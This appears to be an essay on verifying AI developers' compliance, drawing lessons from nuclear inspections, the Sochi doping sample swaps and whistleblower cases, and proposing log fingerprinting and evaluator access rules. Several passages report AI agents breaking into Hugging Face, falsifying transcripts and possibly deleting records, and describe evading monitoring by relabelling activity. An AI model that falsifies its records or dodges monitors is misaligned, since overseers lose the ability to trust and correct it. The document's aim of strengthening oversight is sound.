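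Having several layers of detection helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would detect it 87.5% of the time. But a military project with a small, loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Sensors and taps can't monitor a building where nobody has installed them. For a hidden data centre, intelligence and chip records may be the only layers left, unless its chips can't run without authorisation.

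Baker and colleagues also observe that a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Ghana's party agents did this when they drove past an observed centre to an unobserved one. Putting more inspectors into known labs would therefore add little protection against a government that could easily acquire uncounted chips. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat could combine small violations, using a little unexplained computing in declared data centres and a little elsewhere. Inspectors should total all the discrepancies they find, even those small enough to dismiss individually.

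### Assessments that cover a single training run

Evaluators inside AI labs can repeat the IAEA's mistake at Tuwaitha even if the lab has no hidden data centre. If their contract lets them examine only one training run, they could check its data, logs and saved models thoroughly and truthfully report that they found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the developer could be training a riskier model on the next rack. The developer could also train the approved model further in a run the contract doesn't cover.

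Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is limited in this way because it covers only a handful of models. That is a sensible size for a short project, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the models to hide others. But readers can't generalize the results to OpenAI's other models, and Transluce should say in its report roughly what share of the company's work it could see.

Labels can also limit what an inspection covers. An agent could escape part of Anthropic's monitoring by relabelling its activity. Similarly, a developer could avoid an inspection that covers "training runs" by calling one an experiment, if it could choose the label. A threshold based on computing use is harder to dispute, as long as it also covers a large run that the developer has split into smaller ones.

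Evaluators could start with a total that they can check without relying on the research teams' reports, such as the chip-hours in the company's data centres and on its cloud bills. The developer would then have to assign all of it to named training runs, models in use and other work. Evaluators would examine a random sample of the entries and ask about any chip-hours left unassigned. They could find internal models in the same way, from a list of everything that ran on the company's servers last month, ranked by computing use.

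A developer could show that its list accounted for nearly all its computing while keeping the details of most projects confidential, so evaluators would not need to examine every project in depth. At Tuwaitha, even a one-line description of each building would have given inspectors something to check when they walked past.

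## Gathering evidence the host cannot stage or alter

Inspectors can be in the right building on the right day and still collect bad evidence if the host has cleaned the room, swapped the sample or edited the file. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian staff deceived foreign experts who were watching the drug tests from inside the laboratory.

### Swapped samples at Sochi

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sent eight observers to the 2014 Sochi Games. Their mandate included the laboratory's analysis (Dopinglist, *Andy Parkinson to lead WADA Independent Observer Program at Sochi 2014*). Sobolevsky, Krotov and colleagues (2014), who worked at the laboratory, wrote that it attracted 25 foreign experts, including independent observers, and received 2,134 urine samples during the Olympics. When the observers' report came out that June, WADA's president, Craig Reedie, called the programme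 "every bit as robust and professional as we could have hoped for" (WADA, 2014).

Russia used a simpler method in Moscow, where the laboratory tested urine accurately, told the sports ministry about positive results, and reported a negative whenever the ministry wanted to protect the athlete. DW's *State-run Russian doping at Sochi identified, WADA wants ban* reports 312 orders to "save" an athlete and 265, mostly for foreigners, to let the result stand. This could not have worked in Sochi, where outsiders were watching the analysis, so the urine had to be clean before the tests began.

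Protected athletes therefore supplied clean urine months in advance, and officials froze it. During the Games, the athletes passed on the numbers of their sample bottles. At night, laboratory staff pushed those bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Officers of the FSB, the Russian security service, took the bottles away and removed the caps, which were supposed to be impossible to remove without breaking. Sports Integrity Initiative's *SII Focus 18 July 2016* (2016) reports that the officer responsible had a laboratory pass as a plumbing employee of a building contractor. Staff then poured in the clean urine, added salt or water to match the concentration on the athlete's form, and returned the bottles before morning. The tests that the foreign experts then watched were accurate, but the urine had been swapped.

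Two standard safeguards failed that night. Each sample has a second bottle so that another test can check the first, but both bottles were in the same building, so the staff swapped both. The chain of custody looked intact because the people who moved the bottles also kept the records.

The scheme came to light in 2016, after the laboratory's former director described it to journalists. WADA appointed Richard McLaren to investigate, and he could test the director's story because a laboratory in Lausanne had kept samples from Sochi. His team learned to open the bottles and found that doing so left small scratches. According to Dopinglist's *Sochi Laboratory ran sophisticated doping sample swapping system*, every bottle the team examined showed signs that someone had removed and reused the cap. Some samples contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can, and the DNA in three did not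 match the athlete's. McLaren's report, which WADA (2016) published that July, concluded that the sports ministry had directed the swapping. His second report, in December, covered 44 samples, including two from female ice hockey players that contained male DNA, according to FasterSkier.

This evidence proved the scheme but was often too weak to convict individuals. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 Russian athletes because the evidence against each was insufficient. A scratched cap shows that somebody opened the bottle, but not that the athlete doped or knew about the swap.

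McLaren said in 2016 that the same kind of sample bottle was still fit for that summer's Olympics because staff could easily learn to spot tampering. He had a point, but a seal protects a sample only if somebody examines the seal, and the observers had not looked for the scratches, which had been there since 2014.

### Cleaned-up sites in the Soviet Union and Iran

In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Soviet biological research sites, after a senior Soviet scientist defected and described a secret weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, so the visits depended on a political deal, and the hosts had months to prepare. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who escorted the visitors, later moved to the United States and described how Soviet staff had removed incriminating material, disinfected rooms, rehearsed cover stories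 and filled the timetable with speeches and long meals.

The visitors left convinced that the programme existed. They had seen test chambers for airborne germs and security that made little sense for vaccine research. But they had no physical proof, and the Soviet government denied everything until it collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the programme in 1992. The Soviet hosts could empty a room in a week but couldn't rebuild the institute, so the buildings were better evidence than their contents. In Iraq, later in 1991, inspectors identified an enrichment plant at Tarmiya by its electricity supply, even though its equipment had been removed.

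Iran had years to prepare Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, for inspection. The IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon there in a large steel chamber, and asked for access in early 2012, but Iran refused. Satellite images then showed workers demolishing structures, removing soil and laying asphalt around the suspect building. Iran let the agency have samples in September 2015, but Iranian staff took them while inspectors supervised by video. The IAEA's director general vouched for the procedure. By then the chamber was gone and the building had been renovated. The laboratory found two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency still concluded that its evidence contradicted Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals.

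At Turquzabad, a warehouse site in the same region, the clean-up failed. Israel's prime minister publicly called the site a secret nuclear store in September 2018. Iran had been removing containers and went on to scrape the ground. When IAEA inspectors took their own samples in February 2019, they found particles of processed uranium, and later analysis showed that enrichment or use in a reactor had changed the composition of some of them. Iran has never given an explanation that the agency considers credible.

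The comparison isn't perfect, because Iran may never have used much uranium at Parchin, but time and control over the sampling probably mattered. Inspectors reached Turquzabad within five months of the speech and wiped the surfaces themselves, while Iran had more than three and a half years at Parchin after the first request.

### Seals, cameras and samples

Swipe samples work because an inspector needs to find only a few particles of uranium, so the host would have to remove almost all of them. The inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about ten centimetres square, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles far too small to see. Inspectors bring their own cloths and gloves in sealed bags, so the host can't supply cloths it has already used somewhere harmless.

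A seal lets inspectors leave a container without having to trust whoever is left alone with it. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small capsule that closes over the ends of a wire. Inspectors photograph unique marks on the inside before they attach it. On a later visit, they remove the seal and take it back to Vienna to compare the marks with the photographs. Anyone can cut the wire, but it is very hard to make a replacement seal with the same marks.

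Cameras cover the times between visits. The IAEA's cameras sit in cases that show whether they have been opened, and the newer ones add a digital signature to each image so that nobody can substitute another. The agency also needs to hold the recordings. From February 2021 Iran let the cameras at some of its plants keep running but kept the footage, promising to hand it over once the United States lifted sanctions. That June somebody sabotaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. When inspectors examined the cameras from the site, one was missing its recording unit and memory, so the IAEA had lost the evidence from that camera.

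Splitting a sample protects it only if different people look after the parts, and at Sochi the same people looked after both. UN inspectors did better after the nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. They sealed their samples, flew them to The Hague and divided them among laboratories in several countries. Syrian officials observed the process, and having the host watch makes it harder for the host to claim afterwards that the inspectors planted something. Chemical weapons inspectors also send laboratories control samples whose contents they already know, which exposes a careless or dishonest laboratory.

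Samples are also worth keeping after the first test. Anti-doping authorities can store urine for up to ten years, so an athlete who dopes today risks being caught by tests developed later. When the International Olympic Committee used better methods to retest samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games, it caught more than 100 athletes who had passed at the time.

A chain of custody connects these measures. Everyone who takes or hands over evidence signs for it and records the time and seal number. An hour missing from the record gives the host an excuse to reject the laboratory's findings, even though it does not prove tampering. Some of the people who sign should come from outside the host's organisation, since the paperwork at Sochi could be trusted only as far as the staff who filled it in. A foreign guard beside the refrigerator at night might have done more to prevent tampering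 there than the 25 experts who worked during the day.

### How many items to check

Inspectors can rarely check everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose a site holds N items, the host has falsified d of them, and inspectors check n. Each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all d stay out is about (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectorate decides how large a chance of missing them all it will accept, which it calls β, and solves for n. Nuclear inspectors use the result to plan their visits:

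n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Take 10,000 batches of computer logs, of which a company has falsified 50. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of missing all 50 has to check about 580 batches. The number depends heavily on how much the company has falsified:

| Falsified batches out of 10,000 | Batches to check for a 5% chance of missing them all |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 50 | 580 |
| 5 | 4,510 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

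Inspectors don't know d, so they have to choose the smallest falsification that would matter. Nuclear inspectors can work this out from physics. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so if each container holds half a kilogram, a state would have to empty at least 16 containers to get that much.

AI inspectors have no such minimum, but they can decide how many batches to check based on the kind of violation they fear. If each batch covers one hour, 10,000 batches cover nearly 14 months. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, or 60 batches, and a random sample of about 490 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A long training run would be easier to find. A random sample would be very unlikely to include a single incriminating message, so inspectors should look for that with searches and interviews.

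The formula assumes that checking a falsified item always reveals the falsification. If a check works only half the time, the inspector needs to check twice as many items, or about 1,160 batches in the first example. If it works 5% of the time, even checking all 10,000 batches leaves an 8% chance of missing every falsified one. At Sochi, a routine drug test had almost no chance of exposing a swap, so testing more bottles would have helped very little. An inspectorate with money to spare should usually improve its checks before it enlarges its sample.

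### Copying and fingerprinting digital records

Uranium dust survives a clean-up, but a file that someone has deleted and overwritten may leave no trace. However, inspectors can copy a file perfectly with almost no effort, while they can't copy a urine sample.

Evidence from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory was both staged and altered. WADA lifted the suspension of Russia's anti-doping agency in September 2018 on condition that Russia hand over the laboratory's old test data, and a WADA team copied the data in January 2019. A whistleblower had already given WADA a 2015 copy of the database, so its experts compared the two. Hundreds of suspicious results in the 2015 copy were missing from the 2019 one. Somebody had also set back computer clocks to disguise recent changes and planted fake messages that incriminated the laboratory's former director. Without the 2015 copy, WADA would have had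 a much weaker case.

An inspectorate can ask the host for cryptographic fingerprints of its files, so that it doesn't have to count on a whistleblower having made a copy. A standard program turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. If the program also mixes in some random data, so that nobody can guess short entries, the string reveals essentially nothing about the file's contents, and a company that won't let its logs out of the building can safely hand over their fingerprints.

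At an AI lab, the procedure could run like this:

1. The developer's systems number each batch of logs and compute its fingerprint as soon as the batch is complete.
2. The developer sends the fingerprints to an outside body every hour, and that body records when they arrived.
3. Weeks or months later, evaluators choose batches at random.
4. The developer produces those batches, and the evaluators compute the fingerprints again and compare them.

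The developer has to send the batches' fingerprints before it learns which batches the evaluators want, since it could otherwise prepare those batches first. Numbering the batches exposes any that are missing. The developer can combine 10,000 fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, until a single string represents them all. It then needs to send only that string, and evaluators can check any one batch against it with 14 additional fingerprints. Browsers already rely on logs built this way to catch fraudulent website certificates.

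Sometimes a developer has to delete records, for example because a customer asks. It can delete them and note the reason, and the fingerprint will still show that a record existed.

A fingerprint proves that a log hasn't changed since the developer sent the string, but not that the log was true to begin with. Evaluators need at least one way to compare the log with what the machines did. Read-only access to the live systems would help, because evaluators could see entries as they appear, before anybody has had a reason to edit them. The access should be read-only so that nobody can accuse the evaluators of changing anything. They could also run a harmless job at an unannounced time and ask for that hour's records a month later. If the job is missing from those records, other activity may be missing too.

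*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses checking a declared training run by repeating part of it. An inspector would start from one saved copy of the model, run the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two would not match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how close the match must be. Rival governments would have to repeat the training in a data centre that both trust, which the paper calls "a tall order." If a company has invited the evaluators, the repeat could run on the company's own chips under their supervision.

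Evaluators should also check that they are testing the right model. In April 2025 Meta did very well on a public leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Evaluators could catch a substitution by comparing a fingerprint of the weights they are testing with a fingerprint of the weights on a live server, if they pick the server and run the fingerprinting program themselves. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure areas on AI chips could do this without exposing the weights, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

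### Evidence that the developer prepares

None of this was in place when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI for datasets, which its staff then extracted. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned) that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Even when run honestly, such a search can easily miss agents whose involvement was less obvious. After the investigators noted this gap in a draft report, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by the simpler rule of whether the agent had used the main message board.

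The investigators then tested whether the set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the point in the transcripts where an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked small sections. The check was clever because it compared two kinds of record created by different systems, but OpenAI supplied both. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but without access to the original systems they mostly had to rely on OpenAI's word.

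Even if OpenAI held nothing back, it could have handed over false evidence without knowing it, because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had also deleted other records. Developers should send their logs, as the systems produce them, to storage that no agent has permission to change, and the hourly fingerprints would expose later edits by agents or staff.

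The investigators' AI assistants were another weak point because they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the assistants had misled them. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model that ran nearly all the other agents. OpenAI should keep the encrypted model, as anti-doping authorities keep urine samples, because evaluators may want to test it with better methods in a few years.

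Evaluators got closer to the original evidence in a separate exercise that overlapped with the investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two researchers could read the company's code, the monitor's configuration and internal documents, and that they gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Code that a company runs every day is hard to stage for a visitor, since changing it would disrupt the company's own work. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the patches (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). They could do so in a short return visit.

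The terms for METR's next assessment at OpenAI are better in one important respect. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities and draw its own samples of saved models, training records and monitoring records. But the samples will all come from one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far, so METR can choose freely only within limits that OpenAI accepts.

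Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be valuable because staff wrote them to each other before anyone knew what an inspector would ask. They also contain a lot of private and irrelevant conversation, so a reasonable compromise would let evaluators search the channels of the projects they are assessing. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

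### What evaluators may take out of the building

Constantin reports that during the monitoring exercise, OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers and lent them devices that stayed in the building. Transluce's staff will also use devices that OpenAI provides, but Transluce says they may bring some of their own software and tests.

Such rules are reasonable, because a stolen laptop full of training records could help a rival or a hostile government. Charnock and colleagues list supervision and limits on what evaluators take offsite among the ways to protect a developer's secrets, and they argue that physical security is part of what lets developers show evaluators sensitive systems at all.

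The rules cause few problems while the evaluators are in the building, because the evaluators can look at the original as often as they like. Problems arise later, if the company disputes a finding or another expert wants to check it. By then the evaluators have only their notes and memory, and the company has the only copy of the evidence, which it might delete in a routine clean-up.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a similar restriction for decades. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises instead of sending it to Vienna. In return, the state must keep the information readily available on site for the agency to examine again.

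An AI developer could make the same promise and back it with an archive. Everything the evaluators rely on would go into an encrypted store inside the company, and opening it would require both a key held by the developer and a key held by the evaluators. The evaluators would leave with a 64-character fingerprint of each file, short enough to copy onto paper. In a dispute, a second expert could open the archive on site and use the fingerprints to confirm that nothing had changed. The company could still destroy the archive, but it couldn't alter the files without being detected.

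The archive would have to last for a minimum period, and ten years would match the rule for urine samples. Storing every record of a large training run for that long might be expensive, so the obligation could cover only the batches that evaluators sampled, the models they tested and anything their report cites. At OpenAI, the safety committee of the foundation's board could hold a third set of fingerprints, since it will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

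## Interviewing staff and protecting insiders who report

A company's records contain only what someone wrote down. Staff may also remember a warning that a manager dismissed in a meeting, or know which records a colleague tidied up before the inspectors came. Insiders exposed several of the best-known violations that inspectors had missed, but some waited years before anyone acted on their reports.

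### Hussein Kamel's defection

By mid-1995, UN inspectors had worked in Iraq for four years and believed they had a good overall picture of its missile and chemical weapons programmes, but they were much less sure about biological weapons. They had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could use. On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced germs and toxins for weapons, but denied ever filling any weapons with them. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

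Iraq assumed that Kamel would talk, and it wanted to confess first. Within two weeks it had blamed him for hiding the truth and led the inspectors to his chicken farm, where they collected more than half a million pages of documents. It also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. The inspectors got most of this information from the Iraqi government rather than from Kamel.

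Kamel told the inspectors in Amman that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons after the Gulf War, and searches after the 2003 invasion showed that he was right. The UN kept the interview confidential, and American officials later cited his defection as proof of Iraq's lies without mentioning that he had said the weapons were destroyed. Kamel went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

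### Russian doping and Abbott's infant formula

Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, began telling the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) in 2010 that his employer was helping athletes cheat. His wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had doped, later secretly recorded coaches and athletes discussing drugs. WADA said it had no power to investigate inside Russia until its code changed in 2015, and meanwhile kept accrediting the Moscow laboratory. A WADA official sent the couple to a German journalist, Hajo Seppelt, whose film appeared in December 2014. A WADA commission confirmed the main claims in November 2015, and the world governing body for athletics suspended Russia days later, more than five years after Stepanov first approached WADA.

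Another Russian athlete, the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, emailed WADA in December 2012 and offered to cooperate. *The New York Times* later reported that WADA sent her email to Russian sports officials. A few months after her email, the Russian federation banned her for ten years for a second doping offence.

Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of the Moscow laboratory, got a much faster response. He told the same newspaper in May 2016 that samples had been swapped at Sochi, and WADA appointed an investigator within a week. By then WADA had good reason to believe such a story. But Rodchenkov had helped to run the scheme, and WADA's commission had accused him of destroying more than 1,400 samples, so the investigator needed the scratches on the sample bottles as corroborating evidence.

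A former employee of Abbott's infant formula factory in Sturgis, Michigan, complained to federal labour officials in February 2021. The officials passed the complaint to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where somebody archived the email by mistake, and the agency didn't find it until June 2022. On a routine visit in September 2021, FDA inspectors recorded standing water and poor hand hygiene but did not stop production. In October the FDA received a second, 34-page complaint, which alleged that managers had falsified records, released untested formula and hidden problems from inspectors in 2019.

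The inspectors returned on 31 January 2022, 102 days after that complaint arrived. They swabbed the plant and found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill babies. In February Abbott recalled its formula and closed the plant, which contributed to a national shortage. Nobody matched the bacteria in the plant to those in the sick infants, and Abbott says it had dismissed the employee for breaking food safety rules. The complaint still brought inspectors back to a plant with a serious problem months before the next routine visit.

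### Why famous cases exaggerate the role of insiders

Violations that insiders don't report and inspectors miss never become cases, and those that inspectors catch in the ordinary way seldom get much publicity. A list of famous scandals will therefore overstate the share of violations that insiders expose.

Less selective records still suggest that insiders matter. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees, while external audits exposed only 3%. But these records also include only frauds that somebody discovered, and tips may be useless for exposing some kinds of fraud.

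Inspectors can also uncover deception without insiders, as the IAEA did in 1992 when its chemical analysis showed that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false. At AI companies, outsiders have exposed some of the worst incidents so far. Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it. An inspectorate should make it easy for insiders to come forward, but it can't count on them to do so.

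### Interviewing Iraqi scientists, 2002 and 2003

Inspectors can also approach insiders instead of waiting for them to come forward. Security Council Resolution 1441, of November 2002, gave the inspectors in Iraq extraordinary rights to question anyone in private, wherever they liked, and to take scientists and their families out of the country for interviews.

Iraqi officials said they were encouraging scientists to accept private interviews. But on 27 January 2003 Hans Blix told the Security Council that all 11 people his inspectors had asked for private interviews in Baghdad had insisted on speaking at the offices of Iraq's monitoring agency or with an official present. Blix suggested that they wanted proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Other scientists asked to record the conversation. A scientist who could play the tape to the security service afterwards had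 little to fear from it, and refusing to make a tape would look suspicious.

The first scientist agreed to a private interview only in early February, when war looked likely. By 7 March, 10 of the 38 people Blix's inspectors had approached had accepted their terms, seven of them in the previous week. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March.

The United States had pressed for interviews abroad, where scientists might speak more freely, but none took place. Blix was sceptical of the idea because he could not force anyone to go, and a scientist who took a spouse and children would still leave behind parents, cousins and colleagues whom the government could punish.

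Most of the scientists who did talk said that Iraq had no banned weapons left. They were telling the truth, but Iraq had controlled its witnesses so thoroughly that nobody could tell an honest denial from a rehearsed one, and the scientists' testimony could not help Iraq.

### What makes testimony useful

Witnesses need privacy, so the host should not sit in on interviews or get recordings of them. Ideally, the host should not even know which interview produced a finding. Inspectors can achieve this by interviewing many people, including some they have no particular reason to see.

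Inspectors also need to choose whom they interview. For years the IAEA asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist it believed had led Iran's work on nuclear weapons, and Iran never made him available. A host that selects the interviewees can send people who know nothing and so can answer honestly without revealing anything.

Protection from retaliation affects how much inspectors learn from each interview. Suppose that 10 people in a department of 200 know about a violation, and inspectors interview 20 people at random. If all 10 would speak up, the inspectors have a 66% chance of hearing about it. If half of them would stay quiet out of fear, the chance falls to 41%. The inspectors would then need to interview almost twice as many people to get back to a 66% chance.

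Finally, inspectors have to corroborate what they hear. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and the United States presented his account to the Security Council in February 2003. A few days later, UN inspectors visited the site where he said trucks drove in and out of a building. They found no trace of germs, and a wall blocked the route he had described. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up. The inspectors had handled his tip correctly by using it to decide where to look.

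### Who may talk to evaluators at OpenAI

Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI restrict whom its team can interview and how privately. According to NPR, OpenAI pre-approves the employees who may talk to the team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is worried about a manager's conduct would probably give up at that point.

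OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because staff "tell you what you're missing." The terms Transluce has published cover models, transcripts and documents, but don't mention interviews.

OpenAI has a fair reason to want some control over who talks to assessors, since an engineer who hasn't been briefed might disclose trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. But it could approve whole projects instead of individuals. Everyone who worked on the training run under assessment could then discuss it with the assessors without asking permission or telling anyone they had done so.

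### The attestation rule

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish information from discussions with approved OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among its general protocols for embedded assessments.

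There is a good case for such a rule. Employees speculate, misremember and talk about projects they know only secondhand. If any remark could end up in a report, the company's lawyers would want to sit in on the conversations, and staff would say much less. An attestation is also worth more than a remark, because the company formally makes a specific statement and would look very bad if it turned out to be false. Evaluators ought to corroborate testimony even without such a rule.

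The rule is also better than what came before. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required assessors to get written approval before publishing and to keep even the terms of the agreement secret. Under those terms, an assessor could hardly have told readers that the company had refused to confirm something.

But the company can refuse to attest to the claims that matter most. In a letter to Sam Altman, the American legislators Warren and Trahan write that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke publicly. If an evaluator had heard about the test from that employee and asked Microsoft to attest to it, Microsoft would presumably have refused.

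Independent confirmation is supposed to cover such cases, but it depends on what else the evaluators can see. They could confirm an unapproved test from server logs, while confirming that an executive had dismissed a warning would be much harder, especially without access to internal Slack messages. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source if only three people were in the room.

Financial auditing has a better version of the rule. Auditors ask a company's managers to confirm important facts in writing, but under international standards these confirmations aren't sufficient evidence on their own. If managers refuse to confirm that they have met their basic responsibilities, including giving the auditor all the relevant information, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Managers therefore face a consequence for refusing, whereas OpenAI risks only a sentence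 in a report, which may be too vague to embarrass the company.

A few changes would make OpenAI's rule much harder to abuse. Apollo could send its requests in batches that mix statements from interviews with statements from documents, so that OpenAI couldn't easily tell who had said what. OpenAI would have to answer within, say, ten working days. Apollo would publish the subject of every refusal. Any claim that OpenAI refused to confirm would go in full, with the employee's name removed, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

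### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026, days after it joined the White House accord. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

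The researchers give different accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to Koch, Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

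*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, answers some of the accusations against them. They write that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. They also say Wang was given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

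Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and it may be unable to without revealing the information it wants to protect. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Koch treats the dismissals as proof that companies can't police themselves, which goes further than the known facts support. OpenAI kept working with METR, although the letter had warned that the dismissals might serve as an excuse to end that work.

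The damage to an inspection programme, though, doesn't depend on who is right. An engineer deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question knows that the last person in charge of talking to METR lost his job, and that he says this was the reason. Korbak and colleagues say people they used to work with are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

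OpenAI should do that. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for what they tell an approved evaluator about the subject of the assessment, as long as the evaluator must keep it confidential. If the company wants to dismiss an employee who has recently worked with evaluators, the board's safety committee could review the evidence first. This review would protect the employee, and it would also help the company when it has good grounds for the dismissal but cannot publish them.

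### What companies and the law promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. OpenAI says employees may report to government agencies and have had an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that the policy grew from three pages to 13 in its latest version, but still advises employees to get legal advice and not to rely on company commitments alone.

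Past practice explains some of that caution. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who reported that until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares worth millions of dollars. After Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their shares or enforce the ban.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets some staff go to court if they are punished for making a protected report. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Ziosi notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

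In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches since 2 August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff |
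| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Where they may report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act | The company's own channel, public authorities, and in some cases the public |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Not on the list | Only if the company appoints them to run its channel |

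SB 53 protects a narrow group of employees who report a narrow kind of danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer outside the safety teams would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not cover dangerous conduct that is legal. The European rules are broader, but an employee in San Francisco who sent a report to Brussels could not expect a European court to reinstate them.

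The last row of the table matters most for embedded assessments. SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger to the attorney general, but it may not protect one who tells METR the same thing, even though METR is more likely to understand the problem and could check it the same day.

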